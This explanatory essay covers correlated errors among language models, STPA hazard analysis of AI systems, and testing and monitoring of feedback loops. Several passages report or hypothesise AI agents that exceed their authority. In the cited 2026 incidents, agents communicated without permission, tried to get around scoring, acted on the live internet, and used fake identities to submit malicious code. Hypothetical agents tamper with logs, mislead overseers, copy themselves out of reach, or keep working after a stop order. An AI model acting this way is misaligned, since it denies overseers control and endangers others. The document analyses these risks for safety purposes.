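Employers can avoid a common supplier by choosing different language models, but the models' errors may still not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a set with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

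Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This trend makes it less likely that better models will provide independent second opinions.

Random choice is a low standard, though. People who do not know the capital of Australia often say Sydney without copying anyone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one and may attract better models. Faulty questions can also lead models to the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. On one of them, every model gave the same answer, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. In such cases, the answer key may be wrong.

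*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but 15 people guessing at random among four options would include a correct answer about 98.7% of the time, so this figure is little evidence for the paper's claim that the group "knows" the answer. The majority vote is better evidence, because 15 reasonably accurate models with independent errors should have beaten any one of them.

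Shared errors also make language models less reliable at checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that matches its own. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company.

Incentives may not make the models diverge either. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people learned to choose differently from one another when that brought higher rewards, but language models kept making similar choices. In the paper's own simulated freight market, language models also began with an extreme consensus. Whether that consensus lasted depended on the market's rules, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to the models' choices.

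### The case for sharing a model

Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the harm to applicants. If 90 firms have 90 jobs for 100 people, ten people will be left without work whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though they may not be the same ten.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. When each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of people got no interview even if the firms picked their language models at random. With one shared model, the figure would be 75%, because every firm would interview the same quarter. But when 30 firms each had one job to fill from 60 applicants, sharing a model helped those who found work, because the favoured applicants got several offers and could take the job they liked best. Sharing also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely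 to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

The argument about a fixed number of jobs is convincing for hiring, at least in the short run, but it does not apply where there is no quota. A voice assistant that fails to understand one person does not free a place for someone else, and a bank that wrongly refuses a loan does not have to lend the money to another applicant. In those cases, a shared error can increase the total number of people who go without the service or loan.

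Sharing a model also makes faults easier to find and repair, because auditors have one model to examine and one correction reaches everyone. But an update can also spread a new fault to everyone, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did when it made the model flatter its users.

The accuracy of the models may matter more than their variety. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company, even though these models shared more errors than a random selection did. Among the arrangements that used language models, results were worst when all the firms shared one model picked at random.

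A shared model can also include variety by averaging several separate assessments. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and found that firms sharing such an *ensemble* chose slightly better people than firms with separate models, and clearly better people than firms sharing one ordinary model. The simulated assessments had independent errors, but the Colombian test suggests that language models' errors are probably less independent. Each assessment would also add to the cost, and the last few may add little benefit.

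The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. Suppose an unfamiliar college has good graduates, but there is a 20% chance that the first few hires from it do badly. If five employers learn from one shared record, there is a 20% chance that they all stop hiring from the college and never discover their mistake. If each employer learns only from its own record, that chance falls to 0.03%. A shared model could be designed to recommend some uncertain candidates, but each employer would prefer that another took the risk of hiring them.

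### Diversity and lotteries

One remedy is to require more variety. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. This would prevent the extreme case in which every employer runs the same model, but the language-model results suggest that models from five suppliers could still share many errors. Some employers would also have to give up the most accurate product. A regulator would do better to measure how often the suppliers' models fail the same people than to count suppliers.

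Creel prefers lotteries, in which each firm gives some applicants a random chance of being considered by a person. She argues that people shut out by every employer could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants are not equally qualified, so fairness may require giving jobs to the most qualified.

A shared model does less harm if employers can read more applications. Suppose the three employers from the first example each receive the same 1,000 applications, of which 600 are good, and the model misjudges 10% of the good applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones. It rejects 60 good applicants and 360 unsuitable ones. If each employer has a person read its own random 20% of the rejected applications, there is a 49% chance that at least one employer will consider a given good applicant whom the model rejected.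 The share of good applicants whom nobody considers falls from 10% to about 5%. Each employer reads 84 more applications, about 12 of them from good applicants.

If the employers have no time to read more applications, those 84 must replace 84 that the model accepted, about 78 of them from good applicants. Each employer would then consider 66 fewer good people. As with the lender's lottery, drawing only from applicants just below the threshold would reduce this loss but would not help someone whom the model scores far too low.

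The employers also have to draw lots separately. If the supplier makes one draw and sends the result to all three, an unlucky applicant loses with every employer, and the share of good applicants whom nobody considers falls only to 8%. For a system like pymetrics, it might be cheaper to let people replay the games before each application, so that one poor performance would no longer count against them for a year.

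## Analysing hazards across the whole system, including company and regulator

The three employers in the last section could not see that they were all rejecting the same applicant. Their supplier could have compared the decisions, and a regulator could have asked for the comparison, but only if somebody had first noticed that the information was missing. *Hazard analysis* means looking for such gaps before a system does harm. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. In Tempe, the test car was in a hazardous state whenever its operator looked at her phone, even when the road was empty.

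### Safety as a problem of control

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when controllers fail to enforce a safety constraint. A *controller* is anything that keeps a process within limits, such as a thermostat, a nurse or a government agency. A *safety constraint* is a limit that matters for safety, such as the requirement that a patient with a dangerous infection get treatment within three hours. A broken part is only one possible cause of the failure to enforce a constraint.

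*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), published by the computing association USENIX, states that a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, feedback about the state of that process, and a model of it. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) This *process model* can be in a person's head or in software. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes it as an imperfect reflection of reality that may be wrong. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software's process model wrongly showed the craft as already on the ground.

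A controller also needs enough time to act. A correct order to stop a machine is useless if it arrives after the damage, which is more likely when the machine works much faster than the people overseeing it.

Controllers usually form a hierarchy, in which a regulator constrains a company and the company constrains its staff. An investigator who looks for a single chain of events has to choose where the chain starts, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss point out that this choice is subjective. For an outage, the chain could start when the servers stop, when someone changes a limit or when someone introduces the bug. Unlike these events, a hazardous state can last for weeks before any loss, which gives people time to notice it.

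### Four steps, applied to a sepsis alert

STPA is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. It has the same goals as any other hazard analysis (Leveson, 2013), but it looks for human misjudgements, design flaws and conflicts between controllers as well as broken parts. In the invented example below, a hospital has bought a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours.

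The first step is to list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that a patient dies of sepsis, and the hazard is that a patient with sepsis has gone three hours without antibiotics. Another loss is that treatment injures a patient who did not need it, and the hazard there is that a patient without an infection is receiving antibiotics.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls whom and what information comes back. In this hospital, the model reads each patient's pulse, temperature and test results, and sends the nurse an alert if the estimated risk is above a threshold. The nurse examines the patient and calls the doctor, who orders tests and antibiotics. The hospital's managers set the threshold, decide how many nurses work each shift and can switch the alerts off. The supplier trains the model and sends updates. The regulator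 authorises the product and can order the supplier to correct it.

Information should travel back up the same chain. The doctor learns about the patient from the nurse and the laboratory. The hospital gets figures on how quickly staff deal with alerts, the supplier gets figures on how many cases the model caught, and the regulator gets reports of malfunctions.

The third step is to ask when each control action would be unsafe. STPA recognises four types of *unsafe control action*:

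| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The nurse does not call the doctor about a patient who has sepsis |
| Harmful when given | The doctor orders an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys for a patient who has no infection |
| Wrongly timed | The regulator orders a correction months after hospitals first report missed cases |
| Wrong duration | The hospital switches off the alerts for a software update and leaves them off after the update has finished |

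The fourth step is to find *loss scenarios*, which explain why someone might take an unsafe action or fail to take a necessary one. Falzone and Treynor Sloss look for causes in four places. For the missing call, the nurse may misjudge the situation, or the alert may be misleading or absent. The nurse may also call but not reach the doctor, or the doctor may get the call and not act on it.

One scenario begins when the supplier retrains the model to miss fewer cases. Of the 12 patients who develop sepsis in the hospital each day, the old version caught 8 and the new one catches 10. But the new version sends 80 alerts a day instead of 20, so only 12.5% are correct, down from 40%. Within weeks, the nurses expect alerts to be false. At 2 a.m., a nurse with nine patients gets an alert about a man who had no fever when she last checked. She presses "reviewed" to silence it and plans to check on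 him at four. He has had sepsis without a fever since half past midnight, so by four he is past the three-hour limit, and he later dies.

Nobody above the nurse sees a problem. The hospital's dashboard counts the button press as a response, so it records 98% of alerts as dealt with within five minutes. The supplier's figures show that the model catches more cases than before. The regulator asks only about malfunctions, and there have been none.

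The analysts then turn the scenario into safety constraints. The supplier must tell hospitals how many alerts to expect from each update. The hospital must measure the time until someone examines the patient, and go back to the old version if that time rises. The regulator must also ask about patients who died after staff had silenced an alert. A test of the new model alone would have shown only that it was better at detecting sepsis.

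### STPA on AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a sepsis alert that developers in the Netherlands were designing for premature babies. It also analyses a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. Besides death and injury, its lists of losses include patients' privacy, a doctor's reputation and artists' creativity.

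Rismani and colleagues found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change with the rules around it. A sepsis alert is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the model is in effect controlling the doctors. They therefore advise analysts to draw separate diagrams for different uses. They also add a kind of loss scenario that traditional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change.

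Another common cause was missing feedback between teams. Developers often train a model on data that a different group collected years earlier, and nobody tells that group what is wrong with the data. Neither team would find this gap by checking only its own work.

Rismani, the lead author, did all three analyses, but her access to the people involved varied widely. She had one preliminary meeting and a published paper for the sepsis alert, eight months of monthly meetings for the insulin system, and eight interviews and a workshop for the image generators. Differences between the results may therefore reflect her access as well as the type of AI. She and her colleagues checked the hazards against research and expert opinion but did not measure whether the analyses made any of the systems safer.

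Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) ask in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* what features of AI could cause people to lose control of it. They examine each part of a simple loop in which a person oversees a process that contains an AI. The overseer may think too slowly or know too little to keep up, or may depend on the AI too much to switch it off. Safety constraints may be missing because regulation came too late. An AI with its own goals might obey a shutdown order only if the order did not interfere with those goals.

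The result is a table of prompts that analysts can use in the fourth step of STPA. Barrett and colleagues try it on an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chats, and they don't claim that it is complete. The table covers only the loop itself, not managers, regulators or interactions between AI agents in different systems, so it offers little help with the upper levels of a control structure.

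*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* looks further up, at a company whose AI agents write code for its own systems. This workshop paper applies three methods to the same imagined company:

| Method | Question | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Do the published rules describe a complete control structure? | The rules name someone who can expand an AI's use but nobody who can restrict it |
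| STPA | How could a control action become unsafe? | The order to stop an agent arrives after it has done harm |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Can ordinary work weaken controls that function as designed? | Staff grant more and more exceptions, while reviewers get more code to read |

FRAM also revealed a possible feedback loop. Agents write code, documentation and tests, which later agents read and reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agents have a consistent bias, it could gradually enter the tests that are supposed to catch it. Another finding was that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently, even with plenty of time.

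The researchers built their imagined company from public documents, so a gap in the published rules may not exist in practice. They had no operational data to confirm any of the hazards. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, which could have skewed the results, although people reviewed the output. To their credit, they report two patterns they discarded, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality control.

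### An outage at Google

Google has published more practical experience, although its analyses mostly concern conventional software. The company first used STPA in 2020, according to conference slides by Klein (2025). Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with a 2021 outage. A program at Google monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and cuts the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota allows. Incorrect feedback made a critical service's use look much lower than it was, so the program calculated a quota far below what the service needed.

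Google delayed such cuts for several weeks so that someone could intervene. But nobody received a message about this one, and when it took effect, it caused a significant outage. The quota program had worked as designed. Engineers had paid close attention to how it calculated quotas, but they had a weaker understanding of the feedback it relied on.

In this example, STPA explains an outage that had already happened, which is easier than predicting one. Falzone and Treynor Sloss also report that later analyses found hundreds of scenarios before they caused outages, and that each analysis took some weeks of an engineer's time. They do not estimate how many of these scenarios would have occurred. If a fix prevents an accident, there is no accident to show that the fix was needed, and the same is true of hospital warnings that prevent readmissions.

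Teaching the method was difficult. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical control structure has 10 to 15 boxes, and that people in a two-day workshop struggled to choose the right level of detail. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came. Most people who attended a workshop did not go on to analyse their own systems.

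### Comparisons, costs and limits

None of these studies shows that STPA finds more hazards in AI systems than another method would. Barrett and colleagues say they made no such comparison. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses its three methods to complement one another and does not score them. It rejects older techniques, such as fault tree analysis, without trying them, on the grounds that they trace accidents to failed parts. It also argues that tests of the model would have missed its findings. This is plausible, since no benchmark measures who has the authority to restrict an agent, but the researchers ran no such tests.

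The closest study to a comparison is Mylius (2025), which Barrett and colleagues cite as evidence that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. But an unstructured analysis is a weak baseline. In a stronger trial, several teams would analyse the same AI system before its release, each using a different method. Researchers could later check which teams had listed the incidents that occurred.

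Such a trial would give companies a better basis for choosing between the methods than the opinions of their inventors, who disagree. Erik Hollnagel, the safety researcher who developed FRAM, also proposed an approach to safety called Safety-II, which Leveson calls "a giant step backward". She is criticising the wider approach, not necessarily FRAM.

Even a small analysis takes time. The slides *STPA for program management* (2025) describe an analysis of a training programme about generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which comes to about 50 person-hours. At that rate, a hospital with ten AI tools would need about 500 person-hours, and its tools would probably be more complicated than a training programme. The analysts also need skill, and *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) advises training and practice with a qualified instructor.

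The results depend on judgement, so two competent teams could draw different diagrams and identify different hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* defends the methods on the grounds that they make such judgements visible, so others can challenge them. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. They also acknowledge that a diagram of control and feedback poorly describes people making a decision together.

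Where analysts draw the system boundary affects who has to fix a problem. If the hospital in the sepsis example draws the boundary around itself, the supplier's update is an outside event, and the hospital must test each new version. If the boundary includes the supplier, the analysts can require it to say how many alerts to expect. This second solution takes less work overall, because one supplier can do the work for all its customers, but a hospital cannot impose it without a contract or a regulator's help.

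STPA also gives no probabilities. It can show how a nurse might come to ignore an alert, but not whether this would happen every night or once in ten years. The hospital could estimate the frequency from its records. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* explains that no such estimate is possible yet for loss of control of advanced AI, because there is no agreed sequence of steps to assign probabilities to, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how readily models misbehave are too immature. The paper therefore does not rank its hazards. This avoids false precision, but a company that has identified 200 hazards still has to decide which to fix first.

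### When organisations know about a hazard

Analysts can draw a complete control structure for an organisation that then ignores the warnings it receives. Kroll and colleagues identify six organisational causes of past disasters and see signs of all of them in AI development:

- *Poor risk perception.* Knowledge of a danger is scattered between teams, or everyone assumes that separate failures are too unlikely to coincide.
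- *Bad incentives.* A company rewards growth and releases, while its safety reviewers have no power to stop a launch.
- *Permanent rush.* The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to return it to service sooner, and later lost it in an accident.
- *No bad news.* A stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank's risk staff responded by changing assumptions in their model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
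- *Trust in safe components.* Managers treat good test results for the parts as proof that the whole is safe.
- *Kicking the can.* Designers leave difficult decisions to operators or users, who then take the blame.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the *normalisation of deviance*, in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. An organisation accepts a departure from its safety limits, nothing visibly goes wrong, and the departure becomes normal. Some engineers had warned repeatedly against launching the space shuttle in temperatures below the range its rockets were designed for, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor.

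This is a reinforcing loop, because each uneventful launch makes the next risky one look safer. Something similar could happen in the sepsis example. If silencing an alert without examining the patient causes a death once in 200 times, a nurse who does it 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no deaths. She might then conclude that the shortcut is harmless.

Kroll and colleagues recommend assigning people to question safety claims, but warn that an official critic can become a formality. In experiments, devil's advocates had limited effect when others knew their dissent was not sincere. Critics need independence, information and protection from retaliation, and the organisation has to agree in advance which concerns will stop a launch. A loss scenario from STPA could be one of these concerns, if managers commit to acting on it before they know what the delay will cost.

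The list of causes comes mostly from famous disasters, and the paper does not count the many organisations that rush their work and dislike bad news without ever having a disaster. The six causes are therefore more useful as warning signs than as predictors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how such problems can get past a regulator. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities concerning MCAS, a new software subsystem that could automatically push the aeroplane's nose down. Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

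On both flights a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so the crashes are not pure examples of accidents in which every part works. STAMP helps to explain why one bad sensor was so dangerous. The software received incorrect data about the aeroplane's position, the pilots had an incomplete understanding of the software, and the regulators had evidence from a different aircraft. Replacing the sensor would have corrected only the data going to the software.

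The argument about the tanker resembles Selbst and colleagues' portability trap, and an AI developer could make the same mistake. A model's good record in one product partly reflects that product's users, training and safeguards, which may be missing from the next.

### Whether the danger can come from AI itself

Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI", whether as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions. They object most strongly when these questions distract from how risk arises in specific systems. In their view, AI is not so new that safety engineering has to start again, and researchers who worry about human extinction have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions.

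Their position has the advantage of keeping attention on things that people can inspect and change, such as how a company supervises its models.

Yet the same theory also supports worrying about AI agents in particular. If safety depends on control, an agent that can interfere with its controllers is a hazard. A stuck valve cannot alter the gauge that would reveal the fault, but an AI agent might tamper with the logs its supervisors read, which would corrupt their feedback. It might also mislead the managers or officials who decide what to do, or copy itself to computers they cannot reach, which would leave them unable to act. Each step could make the next easier, since an agent that had altered the logs would be harder to catch.

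*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* points out that FRAM assumes people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it would not suit an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework applies to AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if nobody could control such an AI, the analysis might still show its designers that they should not build it.

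The Hugging Face incident supports part of each position. The impossible tasks and the place to leave messages helped cause the attack, as Kroll and colleagues would expect. But the agents also communicated without permission and looked for ways around the scoring system, so a diagram showing them as passive tools would have been wrong. There is much less evidence that AI agents could weaken a regulator or a court.

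Controllers have long dealt with people who resist control. Companies lobby their regulators, and staff sometimes hide mistakes from managers. Analysts can therefore include an AI agent's possible influence on its overseers in the diagram without treating AI as a danger separate from the system around it. Kroll and colleagues are right that that system matters, but this is no reason to leave the influence out.

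### Loops that weaken institutions

Institutions could also lose control without any agent working against them. Barrett and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues (2025) among the researchers who fear that growing dependence on AI could lead to the *gradual disempowerment* of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most of these roles, people might keep their votes and legal rights but lose much of their bargaining power.

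In STAMP's terms, the public would be a controller whose actions had less and less effect. A reinforcing loop could speed this up. A government that gets a smaller share of its revenue from wage taxes has less reason to protect jobs, so it may encourage more automation, which reduces that share further.

The total effect would depend on the loop gain, which nobody has measured. If automation first cut the share of revenue that comes from wages by 10 percentage points, the total fall would be about 17 points at a gain of 0.4 and 50 at a gain of 0.8.

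A sceptic can point to balancing loops. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and would have a strong reason to demand taxes on AI companies and a share of the proceeds. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and remains a democracy, although it had strong institutions before it found the oil. People could also use AI advisers to notice that they were losing influence and work out a response, if the advisers served their users' interests.

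Defenders of the argument can reply that competition may force companies and governments to keep automating even if they see the danger, because any that stopped would fall behind. AI might also shape the news and advice that voters rely on, which would weaken the balancing loop just when it was needed. Evidence from countries that depend on oil revenue could show whether governments listen less to citizens whose taxes they do not need, but it could not show what happens when the new source of wealth is AI that also advises voters.

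## Testing and monitoring a system while its feedback loops run

A hazard analysis such as STPA can show where a loop might form, but not how strong it will be. Finding that out requires running the loop, in a trial or simulation before release or in the product afterwards.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

Suppose a company builds an app that tells drivers which of two roads to take into town, and tests it on 10,000 recorded journeys. The recorded drivers cannot change their habits in response to the advice. The data come from before the app existed, when almost nobody used one of the roads, a side road. The test includes no rival app sending its own customers down the same road. The app's first 9,999 answers also have no effect on the last journey.

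A fixed test is good for comparing two versions of a model because both face identical questions. But every feedback loop changes at least one thing that the test holds fixed. Codevilla, López and colleagues showed in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two self-driving models with the same error on recorded driving could perform very differently when they steered a simulated car. A car that drifts towards the kerb gives its model a view that the recordings may not contain, so the next steering command can be worse.

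### A trial on 1% of drivers

The company then tries the app on real drivers. In this invented town, the main road always takes 30 minutes. The side road takes 15 minutes plus 30 minutes times the share of drivers on it. At first, everyone uses the main road.

| Share sent to the side road | Side-road journey | Saving per driver sent | Average saving over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.3 min | 14.7 min | 0.1 min |
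| 25% | 22.5 min | 7.5 min | 1.9 min |
| 50% | 30 min | 0 min | 0 min |
| 100% | 45 min | −15 min | −15 min |

A trial that sends a random 1% of drivers down the side road saves each of them 14.7 minutes. Based on this result, the company sends everyone that way, and each driver loses 15 minutes. The trial correctly measured the effect of rerouting a few drivers while the rest stayed on their existing route. Repeating it in 100 similar towns would make that estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't show the effect of rerouting everyone.

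The usual analysis of a randomised trial assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption *interference*. Here, each additional 1% of drivers adds 0.3 minutes to the journey of everyone on the side road.

Interference can also make a small trial understate the benefits of a change. For example, a new messaging feature is of little use to someone whose friends don't have it. Stray and colleagues expected their less hostile feeds to work better across a whole platform for a similar reason. Small trials are also often short, and a company may judge them by the same ratings it trained the model to earn, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

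An easy improvement is to raise the share of drivers sent down the side road in steps and measure the saving at each one. At 5%, each driver sent saves 13.5 minutes, which is 1.2 minutes less than at 1%. A straight line through the two results reaches zero at 50%. The company could make this estimate without sending more than 5% of drivers down the side road. The method fails if the side road flows freely up to some point and then suddenly jams, because the early steps would give no warning.

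### Randomising towns or days

A more direct solution is to randomise whole groups. If the company gives the app to every driver in five towns and to nobody in five others, it will measure the full loss of 15 minutes.

The cost is a loss of statistical precision, because drivers in the same town share its weather and roadworks. If each town has *m* drivers and a fraction ρ of the variation in journey times lies between towns, the trial needs more drivers than an ordinary one by a factor of

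1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 10,000 drivers per town and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 101. The 100,000 drivers in the ten towns then provide about as much information as 990 independent ones.

In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) measured how much the choice of experimental design matters on Airbnb. A listing that becomes cheaper takes some guests from similar listings nearby. Comparing the cheaper listing with the others counts each of these guests twice, as a gain for one listing and a loss for another. The researchers grouped similar listings into clusters and ran two trials of a change in fees, one randomised by listing and the other by cluster. They estimated that 32.6% of the effect in the trial randomised by listing came from this interference. Guests could still move between clusters, so the true bias may have been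 larger.

Few groups are completely separate. Drivers cross town boundaries, and machine-written text from one country can end up in training data everywhere. Salganik and colleagues could keep their eight musical "worlds" apart only because they had built the website themselves. Even then, thousands of participants produced just eight separate histories.

A company with only one town can randomise time periods instead, giving the app to everyone on some days and to nobody on others. This design is called a *switchback*. The Los Angeles police trial used one to compare the algorithm's maps with the analysts'. But officers added to the same police records on both kinds of day, so what they recorded on an algorithm day could influence a map an analyst made later.

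Longer test periods reduce the carry-over from one period to the next but leave fewer periods to compare. If a loop works through a model that the company retrains twice a year, each period has to last at least six months, and ten periods would take at least five years.

### Comparison groups that last for years

To measure effects that build up slowly, a company can keep a random group of users, known as a *holdout*, on the old version. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept 1% of users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used this holdout, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, to compare how far politicians' posts spread in the two groups. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

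A holdout captures years of changes in habits and in the accounts people follow, which a seven-week trial may miss. The main drawback is that people in the holdout go without any improvement, which may be acceptable for a feed but not for a medical warning. The comparison also has to include people who left the platform, since otherwise it would cover only those who were content to stay.

A holdout does not show what would happen if nobody had the new version, because people with chronological feeds still read posts by people with ranked ones. Suppose ranking leads everyone to write posts 10 points more hostile on some scale, and also shows its own users posts 2 points more hostile than average. Comparing the two groups would show only the 2-point difference, not the 10-point increase that affects both.

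### Simulating the closed loop

In a *closed-loop simulation*, the model's output changes a simulated world, which supplies the model's next input. The simulation can cover years of operation in hours, and nobody gets hurt if the result is bad. Researchers can also switch the loop off, as Chapman and colleagues did in their policing simulation. Comparing runs with and without the loop is probably the clearest way to separate its effect from a fault that was already there.

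Simulations are often cheap to run, but it is hard to make the simulated people behave realistically. For example, a programmer who took the side road's journey time from old records would set it at 15 minutes no matter how many drivers used the road, and the disastrous release would pass the simulation.

Language models can simulate users, but they might be too easily satisfied by a product built on a similar model, because Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges tend to accept wrong answers that match their own.

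The methods work better together. Trials at 1% and 5% can supply the congestion figure for a simulation, the simulation can predict what happens at 50%, and a trial in a few whole towns can check the prediction.

### Signals of a growing loop

No trial covers everything that users and other systems will do after release, so somebody has to keep measuring. The right signal depends on the loop:

| Loop | What to measure |
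|---|---|
| Badly served users leave | Errors and departures in each group, counting people who have gone |
| A model selects its own training data | Outcomes for a random sample of the cases it would reject |
| User ratings reward flattery | Whether ratings rise while accuracy falls |
| Reviewers trust the model too much | Errors found when a second person rechecks approved cases |
| Pricing programs react to each other | Whether prices rise faster than costs |
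| Agents influence one another | Messages between agents, and how many tasks trace back to one agent |

Successive changes in a metric are more informative than its level. If one group's error rate rises by 1 point, then 0.5, then 0.25, the loop gain is about 0.5 and the total rise will approach 2 points. If it rises by 1, 1.2 and 1.44 points, the gain is about 1.2 and the rise will continue until something stops it. Measurements are noisy, so a company may need many more than three to estimate the gain.

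Counts of reported incidents are a weaker signal because, like police records, they depend on where people look. Hindustan Times cites the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The increase could mean that more incidents occurred or that more people were looking for them after the Hugging Face attack.

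### When a correct alarm comes too late

Suppose a fault doubles the number of affected accounts every day, and an alarm sounds when the number reaches 100. If staff act *d* days later, the fault will have affected 100 × 2^*d* accounts, which is 200 after one day, 1,600 after four and 102,400 after ten. Acting one day sooner reduces the number as much as halving the alarm threshold would, without causing more false alarms.

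The Hugging Face attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious internal activity until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times. By then, detection could only help with the clean-up. A UN brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* lists monitoring and response among the safeguards that failed at the same time, along with network isolation and the handling of passwords and other credentials.

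Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a faster response by the UK AI Security Institute. Agents in one of its cyber evaluations took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and, within an hour, ended the runs and isolated the machines. That hour is counted from detection and doesn't include any time the activity went unnoticed. One agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to win approval. The project's maintainer, a person outside the institute, refused the code.

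### Rollback and automatic limits

*Rollback*, or restoring an earlier version, works best when the harm comes from the model itself and the company has kept the old version ready, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o. It does not undo changes elsewhere in the system. For example, people on X kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them after they switched it off. If a faulty model has added records to the training data, the next model may learn the same fault, so the company needs to label records with the version that influenced them.

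A stop order also has to reach every part of the system. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated some of the work, keeps working through another service. Operators should therefore practise stopping the whole system and check the result in records that the AI does not control.

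Automatic limits take effect without anyone having to decide to intervene. A limit could keep the route app from sending more than 25% of drivers down the side road, the share at which the town saves the most time. A maximum price of $40 would have stopped the two booksellers' programs in the fourth round. Trading halts work the same way.

Such limits suit fast feedback loops in which dangerous values are easy to recognise. They would not have caught the pricing at the German petrol stations, where prices still looked ordinary. Stopping a system can also be dangerous, so a hospital that automatically switches off a faulty sepsis alert needs enough nurses to examine patients without it.

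Some regulators want firms to be able to stop their AI models. Hindustan Times reports that the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance in June 2026 that would have financial firms classify models partly by their autonomy. The firms would also need to be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including through a kill switch.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, directly addresses feedback loops only in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(4) requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must also "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any such loops.

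The Act's wording makes it less clear how the duty applies when a company keeps a model fixed in use but retrains and replaces it every six months, although the feedback loop can be just as strong. Most shop-pricing programs and social media feeds are also not on the Act's high-risk list.

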